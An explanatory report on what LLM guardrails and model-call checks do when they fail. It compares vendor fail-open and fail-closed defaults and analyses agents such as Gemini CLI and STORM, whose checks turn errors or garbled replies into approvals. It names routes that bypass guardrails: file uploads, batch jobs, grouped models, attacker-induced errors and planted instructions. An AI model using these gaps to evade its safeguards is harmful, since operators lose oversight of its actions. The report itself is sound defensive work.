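# Failing Open or Failing Closed: What LLM Guardrails Do When They Break, Slow Down or Come Under Attack

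## What failing open and failing closed mean for a guardrail

A guardrail is a separate check on a large language model. It reads what a person sends to the model, what the model writes back, or what the model is about to do on a computer, and returns a verdict to allow the content, block it, or escalate it to a slower check, usually a person. Some guardrails are lists of rules. Many are models themselves, either small classifiers trained to sort text into safe and unsafe or general language models that compare the content with a written policy. A general language model used this way is called a judge, and the model it checks is called the generator.

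Guardrails break like any other software. Servers go down, and replies come late or garbled. The application then has to handle content without a verdict from the guardrail. The guardrail has failed open if the application lets the content through, and failed closed if the application blocks it.

### One request, two checks

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a chatbot with a guardrail on each side of the generator. The input guardrail checks the user's message for abuse, attempts to trick the model and requests for personal data. If it allows the message, the generator writes an answer. The output guardrail then checks the answer before the user sees it, mainly to catch harmful replies to innocent-looking questions. Some products run only one of the two checks. The input check can run while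 the generator is already working, so the user may not have to wait for it. The delay from the output check is harder to hide, because the application may have to hold the text back until the check finishes.

If the generator goes down, the user gets an error message and nothing harmful gets out, so there is no choice to make. There is a choice when a call to a guardrail fails, which can happen in several ways. The guardrail's server may be unreachable (an outage), or it may take longer than the application is willing to wait (a timeout). The company hosting it may refuse the call because the application has sent too many in the past minute (a rate limit). Or the application may get a reply it cannot read. Unreadable replies are a particular problem with judges, which answer in text. The models in the comparison returned structured data, the words "harmful" or "unharmful", or yes-or-no scores,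 and Artificial Analysis had to convert these into a single safe-or-unsafe label. It also capped the length of replies, as most applications do. A judge that reasons at length can hit that cap before it gives a verdict, which leaves the application without an answer.

What happens next can depend on one line of code. If the program blocks content only when the reply is "unsafe", a garbled reply lets the content through, and the program fails open even if its programmer never considered that case. If the program instead allows content only when the reply is "safe", it blocks the content after the same garbled reply and so fails closed.

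Some systems deliberately release content before the guardrail has finished checking it. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a judge that reasons through a policy, which takes time and computing power. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its internal version of the judge should check. In some circumstances it also runs the judge asynchronously, so the user sees the answer during the check and OpenAI can intervene afterward. Until the check finishes, the system behaves as if its guardrail had failed open. That may be tolerable for chat, but it is harder to defend for an agent (a model that acts through software tools), which can take actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

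### Locks, firewalls and a rule from 1975

The turned-around test is old advice. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for computers that hold other people's data. One of them, credited to E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The paper argues that a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to fail by refusing access, which is noticed quickly, while one that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing access, which may never be noticed in normal use. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) still showed the page to computer security students four decades later.

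An outage is also easier to notice when a guardrail fails closed. If a chatbot refuses everyone, users complain to support within minutes. When the guardrail fails open, the chatbot keeps answering without checks and looks normal from outside, so the failure shows up only in the logs, and only if someone wrote code to record it.

The idea of failing open or closed is familiar from network firewalls. A router that filters traffic fails closed because it passes nothing when it stops working. Some filtering programs run on the same machine as the services they protect, and these can fail open because a crash may let traffic go straight to those services. Electric door locks generally release when the power fails so that people aren't trapped in the building. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency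 exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

A working paper from the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2016) distinguishes two meanings of "safe". A system that fails safe, such as a traffic signal or a medical monitor, limits the danger the fault causes. A system that fails securely, such as encryption equipment, keeps security at its maximum even if it has to deny service. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that the 1975 rule treats the two as one because it assumes, without stating it, that people use computers to get at information. On that assumption, refusing a request is harmless because the user still has whatever she had before. But when software controls physical objects, a refusal can leave the object out of anyone's control. Massacci's example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of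 March 2019, in which the pilots tried and failed to override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor readings. A US Department of Homeland Security catalog tells organizations to select a failure mode, open or closed, but Massacci points out that it gives no method for selecting one.

Most chatbot traffic fits the 1975 assumption fairly well, because a blocked answer usually leaves the user where she started. Agents fit it less well, because a guardrail that halts an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

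### The default and the threshold

Two settings often go by the same name: the default, which is what the application does when it has no verdict from the guardrail, and the threshold, which is how strong the signs of harm must be before a working guardrail blocks. Changing one doesn't change the other. A bank could run a guardrail that blocks at the slightest sign of harm inside an application that lets everything through when the guardrail times out.

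Changing a guardrail's threshold can change its results substantially, even when nothing is broken. Qwen Guard, a model from Alibaba, labels text safe, unsafe or controversial, and the application has to decide how to treat "controversial". *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested both options on 79,331 text samples. Counting "controversial" as unsafe gave a recall (the share of harmful content caught) of 84% and a precision (the share of flags that were correct) of 69%. Counting it as safe lowered recall to 47% and raised precision to 89%. Those figures imply that the stricter option flagged about 46% of the safe samples and the looser one about 7%. The labels on the safe samples came from an automated toxicity score cut at its midpoint, so the 46% surely includes some text that a person would have flagged too.

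Some papers add to the confusion by using "fail-open rate" for ordinary misses. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tests seven small models as allow-or-block gates. It defines the fail-open rate as the share of prohibited items allowed, and the fail-closed rate as the share of permitted items blocked. These are the false-negative and false-positive rates, calculated entirely from verdicts that working models returned.

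The results on unaltered inputs show why both numbers are needed. The inputs came from three public datasets, which cover attempts to plant instructions in a model's input, attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and toxic messages. The model LAYA-TD wrongly blocked only 1.5% to 4.4% of the permitted messages but let through 61% to 77% of the prohibited ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model used as a baseline, wrongly blocked 97% to 100% of the permitted messages. It missed only 0.7% of the prohibited messages in the planted-instruction set, the lowest miss rate of any model on the three datasets, but that figure is worthless because the model blocked nearly everything.

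A gate that ignored its input and blocked a fixed share of messages at random would have two error rates that add up to 100%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's error rates add up to 101%, 121% and 101% on the three datasets. LAYA-TD's add up to between 64% and 82%, so its decisions do depend on the text, though not much. Moving its threshold would not easily fix this. When LAYA-TD correctly blocked a message, the median probability it gave for blocking was 0.57, barely above the 0.5 threshold, and Azizi and colleagues conclude that the probability is not useful as an adjustable risk threshold.

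None of this affects what an application does when LAYA-TD crashes. An application could always fail closed when LAYA-TD crashed and still let most harmful messages through while every server was running. Another model in the study can return "insufficient evidence" instead of a decision. The default does apply to that answer, because it is neither "allow" nor "block". It is clearer to use "fail open" only when a verdict is missing and to call a wrong "allow" a false negative.

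### How fast and how accurate current guardrails are

Artificial Analysis compared the guardrails in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of them, though the firm says it did the analysis independently. It ran each guardrail on the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It reports recall separately from specificity, the share of safe content that the guardrail allows, because a single score doesn't show which way a guardrail errs. It advises leaning toward whichever error does less harm. A social platform or a creative tool can tolerate a few misses, while a clinical tool or a child-safety filter should accept blocking more safe content.

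*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, September 2026) reports results for each of fifteen guardrails on one set of tests. The table shows seven of them, with recall and specificity calculated from the error rates on plainly worded Russian requests.

| Guardrail | Parameters | Median latency | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 14 ms | 95% | 98% |
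| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 3 billion | 15 ms | 87% | 96% |
| SingGuard-2B | 2 billion | 53 ms | 88% | 99% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 8 billion | 72 ms | 90% | 97% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 12 billion | 86 ms | 62% | 93% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8 billion | 153 ms | 92% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 | 8 billion | 243 ms | 74% | 96% |

Across all fifteen, recall ranged from 57% to 95% and specificity from 91% to 99%. When the requests were disguised with respelling, odd capitals and similar tricks, recall ranged from 59% to 87% and specificity from 76% to 97%. The top row is somewhat suspect because Oblakov and colleagues built that model and wrote the Russian test. For English, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports its developers' own results for a small input guardrail of 0.8 billion parameters, which had 90.5% recall and 4.3% false positives over seven benchmarks.

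The latencies are short compared with the seconds a generator may take to write an answer, but they are medians measured with one request in progress at a time. Timeouts come from the slowest requests on a busy server. Latency also varies with server configuration; HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 14 ms under one and 33 ms under another. A full stack of checks takes longer than a single classifier. NVIDIA reports that the first layer of its own guardrail software adds about half a second on average and raises detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%, and that further layers bring detection close to 99% with little extra delay.

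Neither accuracy study lowers a guardrail's score for failing to answer, so a guardrail that crashed on one request in twenty could still rank first in either. Oblakov and colleagues grade a model only on items where it gave a usable verdict and report missing or unusable verdicts separately. Harsh and colleagues exclude error replies from scoring.

### What an outage costs

Suppose the generator and one guardrail each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the application fails closed, users get an answer only when both are working, which is about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999). If it fails open, users get an answer 99.9% of the time, but about 1,000 requests per million go through unchecked. Failing closed therefore roughly doubles the number of unanswered requests, from 1,000 to 2,000 per million. With a second guardrail on the output side that also fails closed, users get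 an answer about 99.7% of the time.

The generator and the guardrail may not fail independently. If they run in the same data center, they will often go down together, and failing closed then adds less downtime than the sum suggests, because there was no answer to withhold. Downtime is also spread unevenly. A guardrail that is down 0.1% of the time may be down for 43 minutes straight each month, and an application that fails open checks nothing during that time.

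How much harm gets through a guardrail depends on how many requests are harmful. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a guardrail that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will miss 5 harmful requests and block about 5,000 harmless ones. Of its roughly 5,095 blocks, only 95 are correct, which is under 2%.

A false-positive rate of 0.5% is lower than any in the table above. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 4.3% for its input guardrail. At that rate, the same million requests would produce about 43,000 wrong blocks and about 90 correct ones. Precision would be about 0.2%, compared with the 91.8% reported on the benchmarks, because harmful prompts are much rarer in this imagined traffic than in the benchmarks.

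Together, the two sums support failing open. If 1,000 requests per million go unchecked and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the outages let through about 0.1 harmful requests per million, while the working guardrail's ordinary misses let through 5. Raising the guardrail's recall by a single percentage point would stop ten times as many harmful requests as switching the default to closed.

### When blocking on error pays

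The choice comes down to three quantities. Let p be the chance that an unchecked item is harmful, H the cost of allowing a harmful item and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the item costs pH on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H).

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, p is 0.0001, and blocking on error is the better choice only if one allowed harm is worse than 9,999 wrong blocks. That is plainly not true of rude language in a chat window, but it may well be true of instructions that could help someone build a weapon, or of a command that deletes a company's files. Most of the disagreement over defaults is about H, and nobody has a good way to measure it for the worst cases.

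The same inequality also sets the blocking threshold. A working guardrail replaces the general p with an estimate for the item it is checking, and the application should block the item when that estimate passes B / (B + H). When the guardrail breaks, the application has only the general p to go on, so one product can sensibly combine a strict threshold with an open default.

The right default therefore also depends on where in the chain the failure happens. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, a quick classifier chooses what the slow judge reads. If the quick classifier has the error rates from the calculation above, an item it flags has a 1.9% chance of being harmful, nearly 200 times the general rate. If the slow judge then times out, blocking the item is the better choice when letting one harmful item through is worse than wrongly blocking 53 harmless ones. The same company could reasonably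 fail open at the first check and closed at the second.

This reasoning assumes that the check fails by accident, for reasons unrelated to the item. An attacker who can make the check fail on requests they choose pushes p toward one for those requests, which removes the case for failing open. The harm from a wrong block also varies. One refused message is an annoyance, but refusing every user for 43 minutes may drive customers away.

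Real applications also have options between allowing and blocking, such as retrying the check, escalating to a person, or falling back to a reduced service like an answer from a weaker model. A fallback lowers B because the user still gets something, so withholding the original answer is justified for smaller harms. If the fallback cuts B to a tenth, withholding is the better choice once a harm is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block with no fallback, down from 9,999 times.

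## What commercial filters do when they break: Microsoft and Google compared

A developer who hasn't calculated whether to fail open or closed still gets a default, because the guardrail's supplier has already chosen one. Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models it hosts fails open, while Google's guardrail for customer-service agents fails closed.

### Azure: the request completes unfiltered

Companies use Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to run OpenAI's models in their own software. Microsoft passes prompts and answers through classifiers that look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and grade each at one of four severity levels. According to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering." The overview doesn't specify how long the filter has to finish.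 Microsoft's *Content filtering* had almost the same wording in October 2024, and Microsoft repeated the rule in November 2025.

A calling program has to check three places to know what the filter did. When the filter blocks a prompt, the request fails with the error code 400. When the filter blocks an answer, the request succeeds with the code 200, and the `finish_reason` field, which normally records why the model stopped writing, is set to `content_filter`. When the filter itself breaks, the code is also 200, but `finish_reason` has an ordinary value such as `stop`, and the failure shows up only in an error object deeper in the response, with the message "The contents are not filtered." Microsoft lists checking for this object among its best practices, and a program that skips the check will treat an unfiltered answer as one that passed the filter.

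Even a developer who knows about the error object can miss it. *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025), a forum post from January 2025, describes a blocklist set up for a Cantonese term for self-harm. The list worked on prompts, but when the model used the term in an answer, Azure returned the whole answer with `finish_reason` set to `stop`. The error was in a field called `content_filter_result`, while a separate field, `content_filter_results`, was empty. No harm came of it, because the model had mistaken the term for a word meaning applause. The replies offered general troubleshooting tips but did not establish the cause.

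Microsoft's examples put the error in the singular field in 2024 and 2025, but in the plural field by April 2026. The examples give the error code as text, while Microsoft's API reference for the current version of the service lists it as a number. A program is safest if it reads both fields and treats any error as a failed check, whatever its code.

Another option is the turned-around test from the previous section, which releases an answer only if every harm category has a result. It would have caught the failure in the forum post, because the plural field held no results. The test works only if Azure returns a result for each category even when nothing is wrong, which Microsoft says it does from API version 2024-02-01 onward. In the older format, a clean answer has no moderation details, so the test would block everything.

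Software between Azure and the application can also lose these signals. According to Pydantic, its Python agent framework, Pydantic AI, by default raises an error for a filtered answer only when the answer is empty. If some text came back before the filter stopped the answer, the framework passes that text on as ordinary output. Azure returns partial text in rare cases with longer answers.

Microsoft documents settings for how severe content must be before the filter blocks it, but these pages list no setting for what happens on an error. A developer who wants Azure to fail closed has to make the application discard any answer that arrives with the error object.

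### Text that leaves before the verdict

An application can discard an answer only before the user has seen it. Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. In Azure's default streaming mode, the service collects a stretch of text, checks it and releases it before starting on the next. Customers can instead choose a mode called Asynchronous Filter, in which Azure sends the words immediately and runs the filter at the same time. If the filter finds a violation, Azure stops the stream and sends a signal. Microsoft guarantees that signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 English words.

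Microsoft's *Content streaming* includes a sample in which a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The copyright flag covers text up to character 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt, but it arrives after Azure has sent that text. By then, the filter has fully cleared only the first 65 characters. The application then has to remove words that the user may have read. Microsoft warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, might not cover material flagged after release.

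If the filter breaks in this mode, the application has already released the text. It can still monitor `check_offset`, a number that shows how much of the text the filter has checked. If that number stops rising while text keeps arriving, the filter has probably stalled. An application could hold back each word until `check_offset` passes it, but that would bring back the delay the mode was meant to remove.

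Microsoft (2023) restricted the asynchronous mode at launch to approved, trusted customers because harmful text might appear before the filter caught it. Customers still needed approval in October 2024, but by April 2026 any customer could turn it on. Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It recommends the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and writing assistants, provided the application can remove text it has already shown.

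### Google: an error counts as a block

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience V1 API* describes a guardrail for customer-facing agents. A judge reads the customer's message and blocks the conversation if it classifies the message as unsafe. The `fail_open` setting controls what happens when the judge returns an error. It is false by default, so the guardrail blocks the conversation. If the agent's builder sets it to true, the conversation bypasses the guardrail.

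A builder can replace Google's standard security policy with a custom one, which has its own `fail_open` setting. The guardrail then ignores the outer setting, so a team that chose its failure mode before writing a custom policy has to set it again inside that policy.

The closed default can also make the statistics misleading. The reference for this guardrail lists no separate marker for errors, so an outage could look like a sudden rise in unsafe messages unless the builder logs errors some other way.

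Neither company explains its default on these pages, but there is a good case for each. Microsoft serves thousands of applications it knows little about. The same filter may sit in front of a tool that summarizes contracts, a video game and a hospital's note-taking software. In the previous section's inequality, Microsoft doesn't know how bad a wrong block (B) or an allowed harm (H) would be for any of them. If its filter failed closed, one fault could stop all of them at once, including those where almost no request is harmful. Returning the answer with a marker lets the developer, who has a better idea of both B and H, decide whether to use it, which they couldn't do if Microsoft withheld the answer.

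This argument depends on developers reading the marker. Those who don't have probably thought least about safety, and their users get the open default without anyone having chosen it. Microsoft could help them by adding a single Azure setting that lets cautious customers fail closed, while keeping the open default for everyone else.

The builder of a single agent is in a better position to choose. Suppose a store's agent answers questions about deliveries and can issue refunds. A wrongly blocked customer tries again or phones the store, while a manipulative message that gets through may cost money. If letting a harmful message through is 500 times as bad as wrongly blocking a customer, blocking on error is the better choice when more than about one unchecked message in 500 is harmful. That is a lot for an ordinary store, so the cost of refunds alone doesn't justify Google's default. Blocking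 on error makes more sense for agents that can do serious damage or that attract attackers.

### How GOV.UK Chat weighed its guardrail

*Output guardrails* (July 2024) explains why the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, decided to have a judge check each answer. Testers who tried to make the chatbot misbehave had produced problem answers that the team didn't think it could prevent by rewriting the model's instructions.

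The team considered calling a judge separately for each rule or once for all the rules. Separate calls would have been more transparent and could have used different models, but they would have cost more, taken longer and used up the rate limit faster. The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, which had been accurate in the team's tests and could be ready by the pilot's deadline. It noted that combining so many rules in one prompt might make the check more likely to fail.

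Making more calls also increases the chance that a verdict will be missing. If each call fails 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, an application that makes five calls per answer will be missing at least one verdict for about 0.5% of answers. If it fails closed, it will block about five times as many answers because of guardrail errors as it would with a single call.

The team's main worry about the live service was false positives, because they would limit what the chatbot could do for people. It considered false negatives acceptable in a closed pilot. The record contains no rule for a call that returns nothing. The same reasoning would favor failing open in that case, but only during the pilot. A government chatbot open to everyone could mislead more users, and some of them would try to get embarrassing answers from it.

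### Libraries and gateways with a switch

Other suppliers let the developer choose what happens when a guardrail fails, and set only the default. The security company Mend publishes a library that adds guardrails to calls to OpenAI's models. Mend's *Error handling* describes a setting called `raise_guardrail_errors`, which is off by default. When it is off, a guardrail that crashes doesn't stop the request. The library returns a result marked `execution_failed=True` and doesn't count the crash as a violation. When it is on, the crash raises an error in the application, which can then refuse to continue. Mend calls the open setting "fail-safe" and the closed one "fail-secure". Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean nearly the opposite, so a developer who goes by the label alone could pick the wrong setting.

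Mend's examples of faults include a bad configuration, a missing software component and an invalid model name. Unlike a brief outage, these last until someone fixes them. The case for failing open in the previous section assumed a guardrail that failed on one request in a thousand. A guardrail with a mistyped model name fails on every request, so its failures let through a thousand times as many harmful requests until somebody notices. The forum post about Azure may describe such a fault, since the poster reported getting the error every time.

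Failing closed by default would expose the typo on the first request. A developer who prefers to fail open can get most of that protection by sending the guardrail a test message at startup and launching the application only after it returns a verdict.

A plugin connects the open-source agent OpenClaw to Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, the plugin blocks by default when a scan fails. It keeps an incoming message out of the conversation history, replaces an outgoing reply with an apology, and refuses a tool call with a note to try again later. It can also record the failed scan as a critical result in the category "scan-failure". Later stages of the plugin use that record to warn the agent to be extremely cautious and to block tools that edit files or do other sensitive things. If the user sets the plugin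 to fail open, the message goes through without the warning.

The plugin doesn't allow users to combine failing closed with its "probabilistic" mode, in which the model decides whether to request a scan. If the model skips the scan during an outage, no scan fails, so there is no error to trigger a block. A user who wants to fail closed has to make the scans compulsory or turn them off.

API7's AISIX is a gateway, a server that sits between a company's applications and the models they call. It can run guardrails from several suppliers. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, a page of its manual, before version 0.11.0 a guardrail that didn't set `fail_open` let requests through when the service behind it was unreachable. It now blocks them. A company that upgrades without reading the notes may not learn of the change until that service next fails and its applications start refusing requests. An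 upgrade can also loosen a check. Older versions ignored `fail_open` on the built-in filters for keywords and personal data, but newer versions apply it, so a `true` left in an old configuration file takes effect after the upgrade.

AISIX keeps a more detailed record of failures than the other four products. When it fails open, it writes the reason to the request's usage record, for example `lakera_timeout` when the guardrail service Lakera takes too long. Operators can set alerts on these entries. When it fails closed, the caller gets an error that identifies the failure, and a label in the gateway's statistics distinguishes outages from ordinary blocks.

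| Product | Default on error | Who can change it | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Open | The developer, by discarding unfiltered answers in the application | Error object in a response that otherwise looks normal |
| Google's guardrail for customer-experience agents | Closed | The agent's builder, through `fail_open` or the custom policy | No separate marker listed |
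| Mend's library | Open | The developer, through `raise_guardrail_errors` | `execution_failed=True` in the guardrail's result |
| Prisma AIRS plugin for OpenClaw | Closed | Whoever configures the plugin, through `fail_closed` | "scan-failure" result when closed, no warning to the agent when open |
| AISIX gateway, from version 0.11.0 | Closed | The gateway's operator, separately for input and output on most guardrails | Named error when closed, bypass reason in the usage record when open |

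### Routes the setting doesn't reach

These settings matter only where a guardrail runs. AISIX never screens file uploads or downloads, whatever `fail_open` is set to. A keyword rule that would block a sentence in a chat message won't block it in an uploaded file. The usage record doesn't show this gap, because its guardrail fields are empty for file transfers. API7 advises companies to screen files before they reach the gateway.

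The gateway scans requests to start a batch job, in which a model works through many prompts at once. In OpenAI's batch format, however, the request only points to an uploaded file containing the prompts, so a scan of the request alone would miss them.

Other gaps in AISIX come from how an operator assigns guardrails. A company can group several models under one name and let the gateway choose among them, but a guardrail assigned to one of those models doesn't run when a request comes in through the group. A guardrail that isn't assigned to anything never runs, and the gateway accepts this setup as valid but logs a warning. However, according to *Guardrail Behavior*, if the gateway is holding back a streamed answer and finds nothing in it that it can scan, it refuses the answer even when the operator has chosen to fail open.

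Azure has similar gaps. As of June 2026, Microsoft excluded audio models such as Whisper from its guardrails, along with agents built outside its own agent service. An agent's guardrail also completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail doesn't check tool calls for violence, nothing does, even if the model's guardrail checks for violence. On Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Klymok (2025) described trying to trigger every filter category on an agent, which kept answering as if no filter existed.

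A program that looks for error markers finds none on routes like these, because no check ever started. To detect the missing check, it would have to require a verdict.

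## What forty open-source agents do when a model check fails

Many developers write their own model checks instead of using a vendor's filter, so they also decide, deliberately or not, what happens when a check fails. In October 2026, *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues) examined the code of 40 popular open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the coding assistant Aider. It found 496 call sites, places where the program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

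Some of these calls are guardrails, but most do other work, such as choosing the next tool or summarizing a conversation. The program always needs something specific from the reply, which the model may not supply. About 48% of the outputs control what the program does next or run as code, and 73% of those never reach a person who might notice a mistake.

### How the study found missing checks

Reading the code shows only which checks exist. To find missing checks, Weng and colleagues needed a separate statement of what each call should guarantee, which they call the expected contract. It lists the conditions that must hold before the call, in the request and after the reply. For example, if a model picks a tool, one condition is that the program offered that tool.

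They divided the work among four AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The first read the code and described what the call had to achieve, but not how the program did it. The second saw only that description and listed the necessary conditions, each with a concrete example of what could go wrong without it. The third saw only the code and listed the conditions the program enforces. The fourth compared the two lists. This separation helps because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever its programmer overlooked.

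Two people then independently reviewed the agents' work, and a third settled their disagreements. The review covered all the work in most steps and a sample in the two largest. The reviewers, who all co-wrote the study, made 17,428 judgments. Those who reviewed the expected contracts did so without seeing the code.

The separation isn't perfect, because the agent that wrote the descriptions had read the code and could have carried over some of the programmer's choices. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this. Excluding these changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point. The contracts also involve judgment, so other analysts might have listed somewhat different conditions.

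### Many checks, few complete ones

At 82% of call sites, the program runs checks both before and after the call. Only 5.3% of call sites meet their whole expected contract, and the median call site meets a third of it. Across all call sites, 63% of the expected conditions are unmet. Most of the unmet conditions do have a check, but it handles only some values or some routes through the program.

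The 63% is more informative than the 5.3%, which sounds worse than it is because one unmet condition is enough to fail a call site. The typical contract has about four conditions. If each had a 37% chance of being met, independently of the others, only about 2% of call sites would meet all four.

Many programs check the form of a model's reply but not its meaning. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs a reply as Python whenever it contains a certain marker. It checks that there is code to run but not that anyone approved running it. In one test, the model refused a planted request but mentioned the marker in its refusal, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the refusal as Python.

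Weng and colleagues sorted almost all of the 1,697 unmet conditions, which they call gaps, into ten patterns. In one pattern, fail-open handling, the program should reject an invalid reply but instead substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. This pattern accounts for 146 gaps across 30 of the 40 agents. It also accounts for 57 of the 130 cases in which the code permits something the expected contract forbids.

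The pattern also includes behavior that would count as failing closed in a guardrail. One example is JARVIS, an assistant that makes no tool call unless the model's reply contains a "yes". The study presumably counts it because the program treats an unreadable reply as a decision. Fewer than 146 guardrails in the study therefore fail open, though it doesn't give the exact number.

### Gemini CLI: an error becomes an approval

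Gemini CLI is a terminal coding agent that can edit files and execute commands. Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* lists a feature called "Enable Context-Aware Security", which is off by default. If the user turns it on, a model writes a security policy based on the user's prompt, and a judge checks the agent's proposed tool calls against it. The judge has to answer allow, deny or ask the user.

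The code around the judge can return a decision in six places, and five of them return `ALLOW`. The code allows the tool call if the judge's reply is empty, if it can't parse the reply, or if the request to the judge fails. When the policy has no entry for a tool, the judge checks the call against an empty policy. Only the sixth place, which handles replies the code can parse, can block a tool call, but most calls should reach it while the judge is working normally.

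Gemini CLI has two later guards meant to catch a broken check. Both fail closed when a checker throws an exception, which stops the checker and passes the error to the code that called it. But the policy check catches its own errors first and turns them into `ALLOW`, so the later guards receive what looks like an ordinary approval from the judge and do not act.

Layers of guards normally help because one can catch what another misses. Here, the later guards protect against a broken check only if that check reports its own errors, so adding a third guard of the same kind would make no difference. Azure's filter at least attaches an error object when it fails open, but a bare `ALLOW` contains no sign of the error for later code to detect.

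The simplest repair is to let the exception through, so that the later guards block the call. The policy check could also return "ask the user", which is already one of the judge's three answers. Answering an extra question takes someone at the keyboard only a few seconds. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the program must either stop or continue unchecked.

Gemini CLI users have some protection even when the policy check fails, because the default mode asks for approval before it runs tools. Google describes the policy check as an additional layer. The check's fail-open default probably matters most in YOLO mode, which approves every action automatically.

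### STORM: any reply except "No" is a yes

STORM, which researches a topic and writes a Wikipedia-style article about it, first asks a judge whether the user's topic is appropriate. The judge is supposed to answer "Yes." or "No." and give the number of a reason if it rejects the topic. The program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it accepts the topic if the reply is empty or begins with a lowercase "no".

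STORM also goes ahead with the article if the judge declines to discuss the topic and opens its reply with an apology. A model is more likely to refuse when the topic is plainly unsuitable, so these failures are concentrated among the topics the check was meant to stop. The earlier case for failing open relied on the assumption that checks fail for reasons unrelated to the content, which isn't true here.

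STORM does fail closed when the call to the judge throws an exception, and it tells the user that the input is inappropriate. One function can fail closed during an outage but fail open on a garbled reply, so a developer who tested it only by disconnecting the model would conclude that it was safe.

Approving the topic only if the reply is exactly "Yes." would close the gap. It would also reject some good topics, for instance when the reply lacks the period or begins with a friendly sentence, but the program could repeat the check before rejecting a topic.

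### Why programmers write these defaults

Most of the agents' code that runs after a model replies cleans up the reply or recovers from errors. Weng and colleagues counted 557 rules that extract or tidy the usable part of a reply, 479 that handle errors or retry the call, and only 114 that check a value against a list or a range. In their view, current code does more to keep "the pipeline running" than to limit the model's authority.

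An agent may call a model dozens of times during one task, and a single malformed reply shouldn't end the task. Programmers therefore catch the error and substitute something harmless, such as an empty summary. This makes sense for most calls, but when programmers handle a security check the same way, they substitute "allow" because that value keeps the agent working.

The agents don't protect their riskier calls much better than the rest. In the riskier calls, where the reply steers the program or runs as code, 61% of the expected conditions are unmet, compared with 66% in the others. Of the 23 agents in which Weng and colleagues could compare the two kinds of call, 18 gave the riskier calls no stronger protection.

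Programmers also have a reason to loosen a check that fails closed, because it interrupts their own work whenever the model's server has a brief problem.

Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) explains why the company chose to fail closed in an engine that checks agents' actions against rules. Microsoft acknowledges that failing open is simpler and avoids wrong denials, but chose to deny the action on every error, with no setting to change that, because an attacker who could cause errors would otherwise get past all the rules. A mistake in a rule therefore blocks legitimate work until someone fixes it, which Microsoft accepts because the blocked work draws attention to the mistake.

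### How many of the gaps are dangerous

Weng and colleagues checked all 1,697 gaps by hand and ruled out 83% of them as harmless. In 716 cases, the problem arose before the model replied. In another 303, a working check elsewhere in the program stopped the bad value.

That left 290 exploitable gaps, where a bad reply could reach code that acts on it. Several gaps can affect the same reply, so any one of them may not be what makes the harm possible. Weng and colleagues therefore worked out whether enforcing each missing condition would block or at least narrow the path to harm, and found that it would for 114 of the gaps. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

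| Pattern | Gaps | Exploitable | Fix blocks the harm | Fix narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 26 | 19 | 4 |
| Program accepts a reply's content unchecked | 253 | 81 | 11 | 9 |
| Model has more authority than it needs | 90 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Program checks only part of the reply's format | 249 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| Check covers only some routes through the program | 101 | 30 | 0 | 23 |
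| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| All gaps | 1,697 | 290 | 48 | 66 |

Fail-open handling is about as likely to be exploitable as the average gap, but fixing it would have helped in only one case, and only partly. This is probably because an attacker who plants instructions in a web page wants a well-formed reply containing a harmful command, which a program would still accept even if it rejected every malformed reply. Checking that the model chose one of the actions it was offered would help in 23 of 26 exploitable cases, so a team with limited time should start with that check.

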